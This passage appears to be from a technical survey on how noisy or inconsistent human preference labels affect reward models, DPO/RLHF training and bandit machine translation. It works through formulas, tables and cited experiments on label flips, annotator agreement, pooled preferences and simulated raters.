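If annotators prefer response A with probability $p=0.9$ but record the wrong choice with probability $e=0.2$, the probability of a label for A falls to 0.74. The Bradley-Terry model sets the reward gap equal to the log-odds of a label for A, so the gap shrinks from $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ to $\log(0.74/0.26) \approx 1.05$. Even unlimited data would not restore the original gap, because the share of labels for A would converge to 74%.

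| True probability of preferring A | Probability after 20% flips | True reward gap | Learned reward gap | Share of gap kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 56% |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

Flipped labels shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. At a flip rate of $e = 0.2$, no learned gap can exceed 1.39, the log-odds of 0.8, even if everyone prefers the same output. But as long as $e$ is below one half, the output that most people prefer still has the higher reward.

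Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a developer who generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward needs the reward model only to rank them correctly. With enough data, randomly flipped preference labels would do no harm in this case.

The size of the reward gap matters when a penalty holds the policy close to its starting model. Under the formula behind DPO, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of A against B by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $e$ is here the base of natural logarithms. If the starting model produces A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 1, a policy trained with the true gap of 2.2 chooses A over B 90% of the time. If 20% of the labels are flipped, it chooses A only 74% of the time.

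With a weaker penalty, the loss can be negligible or very large, depending on the starting model. At $\beta=0.1$, the true gap multiplies the odds of A by about 3.5 billion, and the shrunken gap multiplies them by about 35,000. If A and B start out equally likely, the trained model almost always chooses A in both cases. But if the starting model is a million times more likely to produce B, the trained model chooses A 99.97% of the time with the true gap and only about 3% of the time with the shrunken gap. Flips therefore do the most harm when the desired behavior is rare in the starting model.

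Halving every reward gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty $\beta$, so a developer could undo a uniform shrinkage by lowering $\beta$. This only partly corrects for random flips, which shrink gaps unevenly. A $\beta$ low enough to restore the clearest preferences will exaggerate the weak ones.

### The cost in labels

Flips also make it harder to learn which output is better. Among $n$ labels for a close pair, the share for the better output exceeds one half by $p-\tfrac12$ on average, and flips reduce this excess to $(1-2e)(p-\tfrac12)$. The sampling error stays at about $1/(2\sqrt n)$. To keep the same ratio of signal to sampling error, a developer needs this many times as many labels:

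$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

For $e=0.2$, close pairs require 2.8 times as many labels. When $p=0.9$, estimating the reward gap with the same precision takes about 5.9 times as many, even if the developer knows the flip rate and corrects for it.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for a whole policy. Their proof uses a loss that corrects for flipped labels and assumes that the developer knows the flip rate. It also assumes that each output's log-probability is linear in fixed features of the output, up to a normalising constant, and that the starting model's outputs cover those features well. The proof gives only an upper bound on the error, so a better method might need fewer labels.

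An earlier paper, *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023), studies labels that annotators deliberately randomise to protect their privacy. It proves that, when rewards are linear in known features, no estimator can avoid a penalty of this order as the flip rate approaches one half, so a better algorithm can only improve the constant.

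Developers rarely know the flip rate, but they can often measure agreement. If two annotators err independently at the same rate $e$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A=(1-e)^2+e^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad 2A-1=(1-2e)^2$$

The number of labels needed is therefore proportional to $1/(2A-1)$. When annotators choose each side half the time, $2A-1$ equals Cohen's kappa, so halving kappa doubles that number.

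| Agreement between two people | Implied error rate of each | Labels needed, relative to error-free ones |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 5.0 |
| 63% | 25% | 3.8 |
| 73% | 16% | 2.2 |
| 80% | 11% | 1.7 |
| 95% | 3% | 1.1 |

On these assumptions, the 73% agreement typical of OpenAI's early projects requires about 2.2 times as many labels as perfect agreement would. The extra labels are expensive but not prohibitive, which helps explain how those projects could succeed.

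The estimate is sensitive to the assumption of equal error rates. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers 63% of the time, which is consistent with more than one pair of error rates. If both groups erred equally often, matching a set of error-free labels would take 3.8 times as many labels from the workers. If the researchers never erred, the workers would have to be wrong 37% of the time, and it would take almost 15 times as many.

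The formula also does not account for mistakes that annotators share. If every annotator prefers a confident but false answer on one pair in ten and judges the rest correctly, agreement is 100% and the formula gives no increase in the number of labels needed, but more labels will only repeat the same mistakes.

The flip rate may also vary from pair to pair. Errors on near-ties matter little, since either output would do. But suppose annotators pick the worse answer 60% of the time when its flaw is hard to spot. More labels on such pairs would make the reward model more likely to score the worse answer higher. The formula doesn't show this, because squaring $1-2e$ removes the minus sign. Two annotators would agree on 52% of these pairs, and the formula would wrongly imply that 25 times as many labels would solve the problem.

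Finally, the formula assumes that every disagreement involves an error. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model and choose A with probability 0.84 on every pair, two of them also agree 73% of the time. No labels have been flipped in this case, so the disagreement doesn't have the effect the formula predicts.

### What split votes reveal

Under the Bradley-Terry model, some disagreement is useful because it shows how much better one output is than another. A vote of 60 to 40 indicates a reward gap of about 0.4, and a vote of 90 to 10 indicates a gap of about 2.2. A unanimous vote shows that the gap is large but puts no upper limit on it.

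*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example in which perfect consistency would lose the information needed to choose the best action. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10. An annotator who compares the outcomes without error always prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, whether the win is 9 or 11. Even unlimited comparisons therefore cannot show whether the agent should gamble.

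A similar choice arises when a chatbot is unsure of a fact. Annotators may all prefer a correct answer to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to a wrong answer, but those unanimous votes do not show how confident the chatbot should be before it guesses.

Inconsistent annotators provide the missing information. If the rewards in the example are a tenth as large, the loss is 1 and the win is either 0.9 or 1.1. Under Bradley-Terry, people then prefer the safe outcome to the loss 73% of the time. They prefer the win to the safe outcome 71% of the time if the win is worth 0.9, and 75% if it is worth 1.1. Comparing the two percentages shows whether the gamble is better than the safe outcome.

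This reading of split votes depends on why annotators disagree. Sun and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry formula follows if each answer has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution with the same spread for every pair. The assumption of equal spread is doubtful if opinions of jokes vary more than opinions of arithmetic. A 60 to 40 split might then mean that two arithmetic answers are nearly equal in quality, or that one joke is much funnier on average but tastes differ widely.

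According to *Time will tell* (2018), we can infer nothing about preferences from noisy choices without assumptions about the distribution of the noise. The paper shows that response times can sometimes replace those assumptions. *ResponseRank* infers preference strength more cautiously from response times or annotator agreement. It compares these signals only within groups of similar comparisons, and uses them to rank preferences by strength rather than to measure directly how strong each one is.

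Random label flips create the same ambiguity. A 74% majority may reflect a 74% preference recorded correctly, or a 90% preference with a fifth of the labels flipped at random.

### A guarantee for finite training

The results so far concern average gradients and rewards learned from plenty of data. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) study how often a model ranks new pairs wrongly after a limited amount of training on $N$ noisy comparisons, with no correction for noise. Their analysis covers DPO and several related methods.

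In one theoretical setup, the prompts fall into two groups with opposite preferred responses. The model represents each prompt as a vector of fixed length with $d$ components, and the vectors in each group cluster around a central direction. A parameter $\gamma$ measures how tightly they cluster. A fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is then flipped at random.

If the groups are far enough apart, then with high probability the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most a constant times

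$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)\quad\text{as long as}\quad \epsilon\le\frac12-C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

where $C$ depends on how far apart the groups are and how long training lasts. The bound on the error does not contain $\epsilon$. Up to the threshold, flips need not cause any noticeable loss of accuracy, and more data moves the threshold closer to one half. For loosely clustered data, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as $1/[\gamma^2(1-2\epsilon)^2]$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the factor from the simple voting argument reappears.

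As $\epsilon$ approaches one half, the error rate rises roughly linearly towards 50%. At one half, the labels contain no information. Above one half, the model learns the opposite preferences, so the curve there mirrors the curve below one half.

The theorem applies only if training stops while the model is still near its starting point, the vectors have at least 64 components, and the two central directions are more than 157 degrees apart, which is almost opposite. It also limits the separation in a way that depends on $N$. These requirements can all hold only if $N$ exceeds $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion comparisons. No preference data set is close to that size, so the theorem suggests how noise behaves but does not guarantee anything about a real training run.

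Im and Li's experiments support the general pattern at realistic sizes. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, on two sets of statements, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. One set was about a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other was about a willingness to make acausal trades, which are bargains between parties who cannot communicate. The model's internal representations separated the two sides of the trade set much more clearly, by a distance of 18.3 compared with 5.1 for the safety set. As the flip rate rose, accuracy on the safety set began a steady decline while accuracy on the trade set was still high.

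Noise looks harmless here partly because the measure of error counts only whether the model ranks two responses correctly. It does not capture how noise shrinks the gaps between rewards, which matters when a policy is trained with a penalty.

### Pooling people who want different things

In the random-flip model, annotators share a preference and sometimes misreport it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when they don't share one. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but does not reach the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed or a passing mood.

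They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks outputs by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An output's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another output. The result assumes that every pair appears equally often, and it follows from the condition for the best fit. For each output $a$, training adjusts the rewards until predicted and observed wins match:

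$$\sum_{b}\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_{b}P(a\text{ beats }b)$$

The left-hand side rises with $r_a$, so the output with the most wins must have the highest reward. The equation has no term for how strongly people preferred the outputs they voted for.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises school students on paying for college. Most users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are in that wealthier group, and the chatbot can leave the grants out, mention them briefly or explain them in full. The invented utilities below show how much each group values each answer.

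| Answer | Wealthier users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention | 6 | 0 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Brief mention | 5 | 8 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Full explanation | 3 | 10 | 4.4 | 0.2 |

The brief mention has the highest average utility, but leaving the grant out wins 80% of its comparisons and gets the highest reward. A policy that always leaves the grant out gives users an average utility of 4.8, compared with 4.9 for choosing among the three answers at random. Training would therefore have made users slightly worse off on average, even though no annotator made a mistake.

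Ratings can avoid this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a reward model to numerical scores by least squares recovers the average utility if people report their utilities accurately. That requires a common scale, and the usual correction for inconsistent scales can bring the problem back. If each user in the example rates all three answers and the developer standardises each user's scores, as the Heidelberg researchers did, the answer that leaves out the grant ranks first again, because standardising removes the evidence that low-income users care more.

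Comparisons rank outputs correctly by average utility in some cases, such as when people's departures from the average are independent from one output to the next and have the same distribution for each, with no systematic split between groups. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if each person always picks the output they value more, no algorithm can recover the correct ranking in every case, even from unlimited comparisons.

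Wavering by individual users helps in this case too. Suppose each user in the example follows a Bradley-Terry rule based on their own utilities, choosing an answer worth 1 point more to them 60% of the time and one worth 8 points more 96% of the time. Wealthier users now often vote for the brief mention, while low-income users hardly ever vote to leave the grant out. The Borda counts become 0.56 for the brief mention and 0.55 for no mention, so the brief mention, which has the highest average utility, narrowly wins.

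*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how far training can still fall short of the best achievable average utility, in the worst case, when people waver in this way. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and a person facing the largest possible gap picks the better output 99.3% of the time. With one comparison per person and many possible outputs, no method can guarantee more than about two-fifths of the best average. Ranking by Borda count guarantees at least about a sixth.

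The guarantee for RLHF can become far weaker when a penalty or limit keeps the policy near its starting model. The reward model fits the pairs that annotators see often, at the expense of rare ones. If the starting model mostly produces two outputs that annotators seldom compared with each other, the reward model may rank them wrongly, and the penalty or limit keeps the policy from moving far from those two outputs. An alternative called Nash learning searches for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues show that it keeps the two-fifths guarantee even with the penalty or limit. These guarantees describe the worst case over all possible populations, so typical losses may be much smaller.

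Pooling preference data collected for different aims affects the reward model trained on it. Anthropic's data has one part labeled for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on pairs of answers to prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. The combined model was also less accurate at judging helpfulness than the helpfulness model (68.2% against 72.6%). These results are consistent with a compromise between the two aims, but they don't test the Borda formula. A separate simulation with known utilities did test it, and the learned rewards closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average utility.

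## Simulated raters of machine translation

In theory, random errors in ratings slow a model's learning without misdirecting it, but the theory does not establish how much quality a real system would lose. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, measured this loss for machine translation. All the earlier work they knew of assumed that the score a system received was exactly the quantity it should maximise. They distorted the score to resemble a person's rating and checked how much less the system improved. All ratings during training were simulated, so they could repeat the same training with exact and distorted scores, which would be very expensive with people.

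### One score per translation

The experiment imitates a website that translates a post and asks the reader to rate the translation from one to five stars. The model receives a sentence, produces one translation and gets one score. The score does not show which words were wrong or what a better translation would have been. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-word outputs, and the model receives a score for only one. Researchers call this bandit learning, after the slot machine, because a gambler sees what the chosen machine paid but not what the others would have paid.

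Nguyen and colleagues used a method called advantage actor-critic. The actor is the translation model. The critic is a second network, which reads the source sentence and the words translated so far and predicts the final score. Training repeats four steps:

1. The translation model samples a translation, word by word.
2. The simulated rater scores the finished translation.
3. For each word, the method subtracts the critic's prediction just before that word from the score. If the result is positive, the word becomes more probable in that context, and if it is negative, less probable.
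4. The critic's predictions move towards the score.

This is the REINFORCE update applied word by word, with the critic's prediction subtracted from the score. The prediction serves the same purpose as the running average in the Heidelberg experiment, but it differs for each sentence, so a mediocre score on a hard sentence can still be above the prediction and count as a success.

### An automatic score in place of an expert

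Nguyen and colleagues needed a true score to distort, and used BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches one written by a person. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) explain how it works in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*. BLEU calculates the share of the output's words that also appear in the human translation, called the reference, and the equivalent shares for sequences of two, three and four words. A repeated word counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, reduced if the output is too short. It runs from 0 to 1, though researchers usually multiply it by 100 and speak of points.

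BLEU was designed to score whole collections of text. A single sentence with no matching four-word sequence would score zero. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by adding one to the counts for longer sequences, a technique from *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014).

Suppose the model translates "Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt" as "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital". The table shows its score against two invented references, with the adjusted counts for longer sequences.

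| Reference | Single words | Two words | Three words | Four words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe thunderstorm over the capital | 4/5 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.75 |
| Violent storm above the capital | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.34 |

The translation and both references are reasonable, but the translation's score falls by more than half when the reference happens to use different words. The experiment treats whichever score results as the expert's true opinion.

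### Three distortions

The lower score, 0.34, is typical of the experiment. Before training on ratings, the models averaged 0.38 on German and 0.33 on Chinese.

People usually rate on a coarse scale, so the first distortion rounds the score $s$ to one of $g+1$ evenly spaced values:

$$\text{rating}=\frac{\operatorname{round}(g\,s)}{g}$$

With $g=5$, the possible ratings are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1, and a score of 0.34 becomes 0.4. With $g=1$, which is like a thumbs up or down, the same score becomes 0.

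To model inconsistency, Nguyen and colleagues used 7,200 translations that several crowd workers had rated by comparing them with a reference. They took the average rating of each translation as correct and measured how far individual ratings strayed from it. People largely agreed about very bad and very good translations, but when the average was 50 out of 100, individual ratings could easily be anywhere from 20 to 80. Two straight lines approximate this pattern, and the simulated rating comes from a normal distribution with a matching spread:

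$$\text{rating}\sim\mathcal N\big(s,\ \lambda\,\sigma(s)^2\big),\qquad \sigma(s)=\begin{cases}0.64\,s-0.02 & \text{if } s<50\\ -0.67\,s+67 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 to 100, and $\lambda=1$ reproduces the crowd workers' variance. For a score of 34, the standard deviation is 21.7, so about two-thirds of ratings fall between 12 and 56. If the critic predicted 30, training on the exact score would make this translation more probable. But a rating with human-level noise falls below 30 about 43% of the time, and training on such a rating would make the translation less probable.

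Finally, some people are harsh and others generous. Nguyen and colleagues modelled this by raising the score, again between 0 and 1, to a power:

$$\text{rating}=s^{\rho}$$

A harsh rater with $\rho=2$ lowers a score of 0.34 to 0.12, and a generous one with $\rho=0.5$ raises it to 0.58. At $\rho=4$, the harshest setting in the experiment, the rating is 0.01.

### Gains with exact and distorted scores

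The models translated TED talks from German and Chinese into English. Nguyen and colleagues first trained them on about 190,000 sentences with reference translations, then on a single pass through about 165,000 sentences with simulated ratings. They repeated each experiment five times. Their main measure was the average true score of the translations the model produced during this pass. They also computed ordinary BLEU on talks the model had never seen.

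| Result, in BLEU points | German–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Average sentence score before ratings | 38.26 | 32.79 |
| Gain from exact ratings | 2.82 | 1.08 |
| Gain from reference translations instead | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| BLEU on unseen talks before ratings | 24.94 | 13.73 |
| Gain from exact ratings | 1.82 | 0.86 |
| Gain from reference translations instead | 1.48 | 1.18 |

Training on exact ratings improved the average sentence score much more than another training pass on reference translations did. That comparison favours ratings, because the models trained on them were maximising the same score that the experiment measured. On unseen talks, ratings worked better for German, and reference translations worked better for Chinese.

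Nguyen and colleagues then applied the three distortions separately.

| Distortion | Setting | Effect on the gain in average sentence score |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Six or more possible ratings | No loss |
| Rounding | Two possible ratings | Smaller gain, but still at least 1 point |
| Variance | About 20% of the crowd workers' | No loss |
| Variance | Equal to the crowd workers' | About 30% lost in both languages |
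| Variance | Up to five times the crowd workers' | Rapidly shrinking gain, but still some improvement |
| Skew | Most settings | At least 90% of the gain kept |
| Skew | Harshest setting ($\rho=4$) | Up to 35% lost (Chinese) |

The results on unseen talks followed a similar pattern.

Rounding and skew probably did little damage because neither can reverse the order of two translations. A harsh rater still scores the better one higher, and the critic learns to predict low scores. Rounding only hides small differences. Random variance often reverses the order, and it was the most harmful of the three.

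### Was the training robust?

The paper's abstract describes the method as "robust to skewed, high-variance, granular feedback modeled after actual human behaviors", and its introduction says that realistic noise does not significantly degrade results. This is true of rounding and moderate skew, but the models lost nearly a third of their improvement at the variance measured in real ratings. By contrast, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) cites the same experiment as an illustration of "how badly" translation systems can handle human-level noise.

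Both descriptions are defensible because they use different standards. Noisy ratings still improved the models by about 2 points for German and 0.75 for Chinese. But a developer deciding how to spend money on ratings would want to know about the missing 30%.

The 20% figure refers to variance, so the typical error is still 45% as large as a crowd worker's. Averaging five independent ratings of each translation would reduce the variance to 20%, which suggests that it would recover the full gain.

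However, the money for five raters may be better spent on rating new translations than on rating the same one repeatedly. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the model five passes over the sentences with exact scores, rating a new attempt each time, the gains rose to 6.73 points for German and 4.56 for Chinese. If human-level noise again removed 30%, the German gain would be about 4.7 points, compared with 2.82 for five raters judging a single attempt. This is only a rough calculation, because they did not test noisy ratings over several passes.

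How much variance matters also depends on what the ratings are for. In *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback*, Naradowsky, Zhang and Duh (2020) applied the same kinds of distortion to an easier problem, learning which of eight finished translation systems to use. Variance did no visible harm. Skew was the most damaging distortion overall, reducing one learning method's BLEU from 48.9 to 45.2, although another method did slightly better with skewed scores than with exact ones. Choosing a system mainly requires a good estimate of each one's average score, and random errors soon cancel out in an average. Training a translation model requires adjusting word probabilities in a vast number of contexts, with far fewer ratings for each.

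### Did the improvement come from the ratings?

A model can look resistant to noise in the ratings if part of its improvement doesn't depend on them. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-English model with a reward based on BLEU, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every output a reward of 1, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72. They suspected that training had mostly increased the model's confidence in words it already gave high probability, which can raise BLEU by itself.

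The objection applies less directly to Nguyen and colleagues because they used a critic. If every translation received the same reward, the critic would learn to predict it, and the difference between the actual and predicted reward, which drives the updates, would shrink to zero. Their gains also fell as the ratings became noisier, so the ratings evidently contributed to the gains.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found that the value of ratings depends on how much the model has left to learn. They trained one model on TED talks and another on general text, then gave both BLEU-based rewards for translating TED talks. The model trained on TED talks gained around half a point from simple reinforcement learning, while the other gained up to 4.5. A constant reward gave the second model only 0.09 points, even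 at a learning rate chosen to limit the damage.

In the 2017 experiment, more than 95% of the sentences in the rating stage had already appeared in the first stage with their reference translations, so the ratings could add little new information. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the main measure therefore mostly reflects how well a model can improve on its earlier answers. Noise in the ratings might do more or less harm when a model has to learn a new subject from ratings alone.

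### BLEU as the truth

When a simulation uses BLEU as the true score, researchers can measure exactly how much noise in the ratings lowers a model's quality, but only as measured by BLEU. Papineni and colleagues found that BLEU had correlations of 0.96 and 0.99 with two groups of human judges for Chinese-English translation. However, they calculated these correlations from the average scores of three systems and two human translators, so the figures are weak evidence of how well BLEU rates single sentences. Researchers now have better measures, and Freitag, Rei and colleagues included the advice "Stop Using BLEU" in the subtitle of *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*. Scoring individual passages is still difficult, according to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, which includes BLEU only as a baseline.

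Using BLEU may also lead the simulation to exaggerate how much people disagree about good translations whose wording differs from the reference. The variance formula comes from human ratings out of 100, but the experiment applies it to BLEU scores, treating a BLEU of 0.34 as a human rating of 34. People might well give "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital" a 90, for which the formula gives a standard deviation of only 6.7. Because the translation's BLEU is 0.34, the simulation uses 21.7 instead.

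The fitted variance might be too high for experts as well. Nguyen and colleagues present it as a model of expert ratings, but the data came from non-expert crowd workers.

### Raters with habits and sentences that divide them

The simulation does not model individual raters. It draws a new random error for each rating, and in each skewed run all ratings are equally harsh or equally generous. Nguyen and colleagues note that real non-experts tend to fall into two groups, one harsh and one generous. If half the ratings of a translation worth 0.34 came from people with $\rho=2$ and half from people with $\rho=0.5$, the difference between the groups alone would give the ratings a standard deviation of 0.23, slightly more than the full human-level noise for that score. The finding that skew is nearly harmless therefore holds only if all raters are skewed in the same way.

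The crowd workers' variance presumably already includes some differences in harshness, but the simulation treats these differences as unpredictable errors. A developer who knows which rater gave each score can remove much of this variation by standardising the scores, as Kreutzer and colleagues did. Even professionals' scores need such corrections. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reports that raters trained in the same detailed scoring scheme had average scores up to about 20% above or below the mean for English-German and 30% for Chinese-English.

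The other simplification is that the size of the simulated error depends on a translation's score but not on its content, so a greeting and a long technical sentence with the same score get equally noisy ratings. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that real noise probably depends on the input. They leave open how to handle such noise, how to model individual annotators' preferences and whether to learn a personalised model for each user. They also suggest choosing which translations to have rated, so that training needs fewer ratings.

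Later research on translation evaluation has made some progress with noise that varies with the input. *Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2022) describes a model that predicts a translation's quality score and how uncertain that score is, using annotator disagreement as a guide to the uncertainty. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation Through the Lens of Annotators* (2025) reports that signs of uncertainty inside a translation model match human error labels more closely when the labels combine several annotators' judgments. Such signs might therefore help predict where people will disagree.

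If raters disagree most about the sentences that a model translates worst, ratings will be least reliable where the model has most to learn, and the loss could exceed the 30% in the simulation. But a developer that can predict which sentences will divide raters can pay for extra ratings of those sentences and use single ratings for the rest.

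## Language models trained on deliberately corrupted preferences

Nguyen and colleagues could measure the cost of noisy ratings because they chose the true score themselves. Researchers who study comparisons do the same with a gold reward model, whose scores they treat as the truth. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. A language model produces pairs of outputs, and the gold model picks the better output in each pair.
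2. The researchers corrupt a set share of these labels, called the noise rate.
3. They train a language model on the corrupted comparisons.
4. The gold model compares the trained model's outputs with another model's, usually the same model before training. The share of prompts on which the trained model does better is its win rate.

Repeating the experiment at several noise rates shows how much wrong labels harm the model as they become more common. Artificial errors may not act like real disagreement, however. For this reason, AlpacaFarm, which presents a simulator of human feedback, also reports results from the same training with human judgements.

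### Simulated teachers for robots

The design comes from robotics. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, trained simulated robots to walk and to handle objects. A simulated teacher compared two short clips of a robot's behaviour and said which was better. Each task has a programmed reward, so the researchers knew the right answer. They started from a perfect teacher and changed one thing at a time:

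- The stochastic teacher follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it often gets close calls wrong.
- The mistake teacher reverses 10% of its answers.
- The myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip. A step ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one.
- The skipping teacher declines to compare two clips that are both poor.
- The "equal" teacher calls close pairs a tie.

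Wrong answers clearly hurt performance. Both learning algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and "equal" teachers, but often did badly with the stochastic and mistake teachers. On hard tasks such as controlling a four-legged robot, ties and skipped questions were even more useful than perfect answers. In these tasks, at least, it was better for a teacher who could not tell two clips apart to say so than to guess.

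### The first curve for language models

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) adapted the method to text. They dropped the myopic, skipping and "equal" teachers, arguing, for example, that readers do not usually judge a text by its last part.

They studied two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in Anthropic's dialogues. For each task, they trained a gold model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons. They first trained a smaller model, with 770 million parameters, to imitate example outputs. It then wrote eight outputs for each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs for the gold model to label. After corrupting the labels, they trained the smaller model on them with DPO and measured its win rate against the version from before DPO. They repeated each experiment five to ten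 times.

They corrupted the labels in three ways. Random noise consists of random flips. Gaussian noise adds a random error to each output's reward before comparing them, which imitates a reward model that is only roughly right. Stochastic noise imitates an inconsistent person, who picks the better output $y_w$ over the worse output $y_l$ with probability

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r^*(y_w)-r^*(y_l)}{\gamma}\right)$$

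Here $r^*$ is the gold reward, and a higher temperature $\gamma$ makes the choice more random. Gao and colleagues raised $\gamma$ until the share of wrong labels reached their target. To make 20% of the labels wrong, they needed $\gamma=0.9$ on the summaries and 0.53 on the dialogues.

At $\gamma=1$, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. By interpolation between their settings, an annotator who followed it exactly would contradict the gold model on about 21% of the summary pairs and 29% of the dialogue pairs. Careful annotators can therefore produce noise rates in this range when the outputs are similar in quality. Sun and colleagues give an example in which the quality of a model's answers is normally distributed. Making the spread of quality about three times as wide raises the same annotator's share of correct labels from 67% to 84%.

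### Where the 30-point loss occurs

Every kind of noise lowered the win rate, but it fell much faster at high noise rates. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, since the model beat the version from before training more than half the time. At 50% noise, where the labels are random, the win rate fell below one half, so training made the model slightly worse.

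The paper's abstract describes only the steepest part of the curve, where ten more points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. This drop occurs between 40% and 50% noise, the last step in the experiment, as the preference labels go from carrying little information to carrying none. Gao and colleagues cite noise rates below this range, from 19% to 37%, for crowd workers on one chatbot benchmark.

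In theory, when a share $e$ of labels is wrong, each label for a close pair is worth roughly $(1-2e)^2$ error-free ones, which may explain why the curve bends. The Reddit data has about 93,000 training examples, so four pairs per example would make about 370,000 comparisons.

| Noise rate | Rough equivalent in error-free comparisons |
|---|---|
| 10% | 240,000 |
| 20% | 130,000 |
| 30% | 60,000 |
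| 40% | 15,000 |
| 45% | 3,700 |
| 50% | 0 |

A model trained on plenty of data usually loses little performance when some of that data is removed. This would explain why moving from 0% to 30% noise does little harm, since the 60,000 good comparisons that remain are enough for most of the improvement. With only 10,000 comparisons, performance would probably start to fall steeply at a much lower noise level. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they did not vary the amount of data in this part of their work.

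At the same rate, the three kinds of noise did not differ significantly in their effect. This is a little surprising, because stochastic and Gaussian errors fall mostly on close pairs, where a wrong label should matter less. One possible reason is that the same model wrote both outputs in every pair, so there may have been few easy pairs for random flips to mislabel. None of the three kinds of noise depends on a feature of the text such as its length, so the experiment does not show what happens when annotators all prefer long answers.

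### A much flatter curve

Later tests on Anthropic's data found a far smaller effect. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 20,000 comparisons from each of two data sets: Anthropic's, which people had labeled, and UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labeled. They first reversed some of the labels at random. After training, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether the trained model's answer was more helpful than a reference answer.

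| Added flips | DPO win rate, Anthropic | DPO win rate, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.5% | 60.3% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| 40% | 79.6% | 55.5% |

Reversing 40% of the labels lowered performance by less than five points on either data set. The averages cover ten random seeds, but the seeds varied only the sampling of answers after training, so the small differences between rows could partly reflect chance in a training run. Even so, the table shows no loss close to 20 or 30 points.

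### Noise that was already there

Anthropic's labels were not perfect to begin with, so the first row of the table does not describe training without noise. Suppose a share $e$ of the labels is already wrong and the researchers then reverse a share $q$ at random. A label ends up wrong if it was wrong and stayed as it was, or if it was right and the researchers reversed it:

$$t=e(1-q)+q(1-e)=e+q-2eq$$

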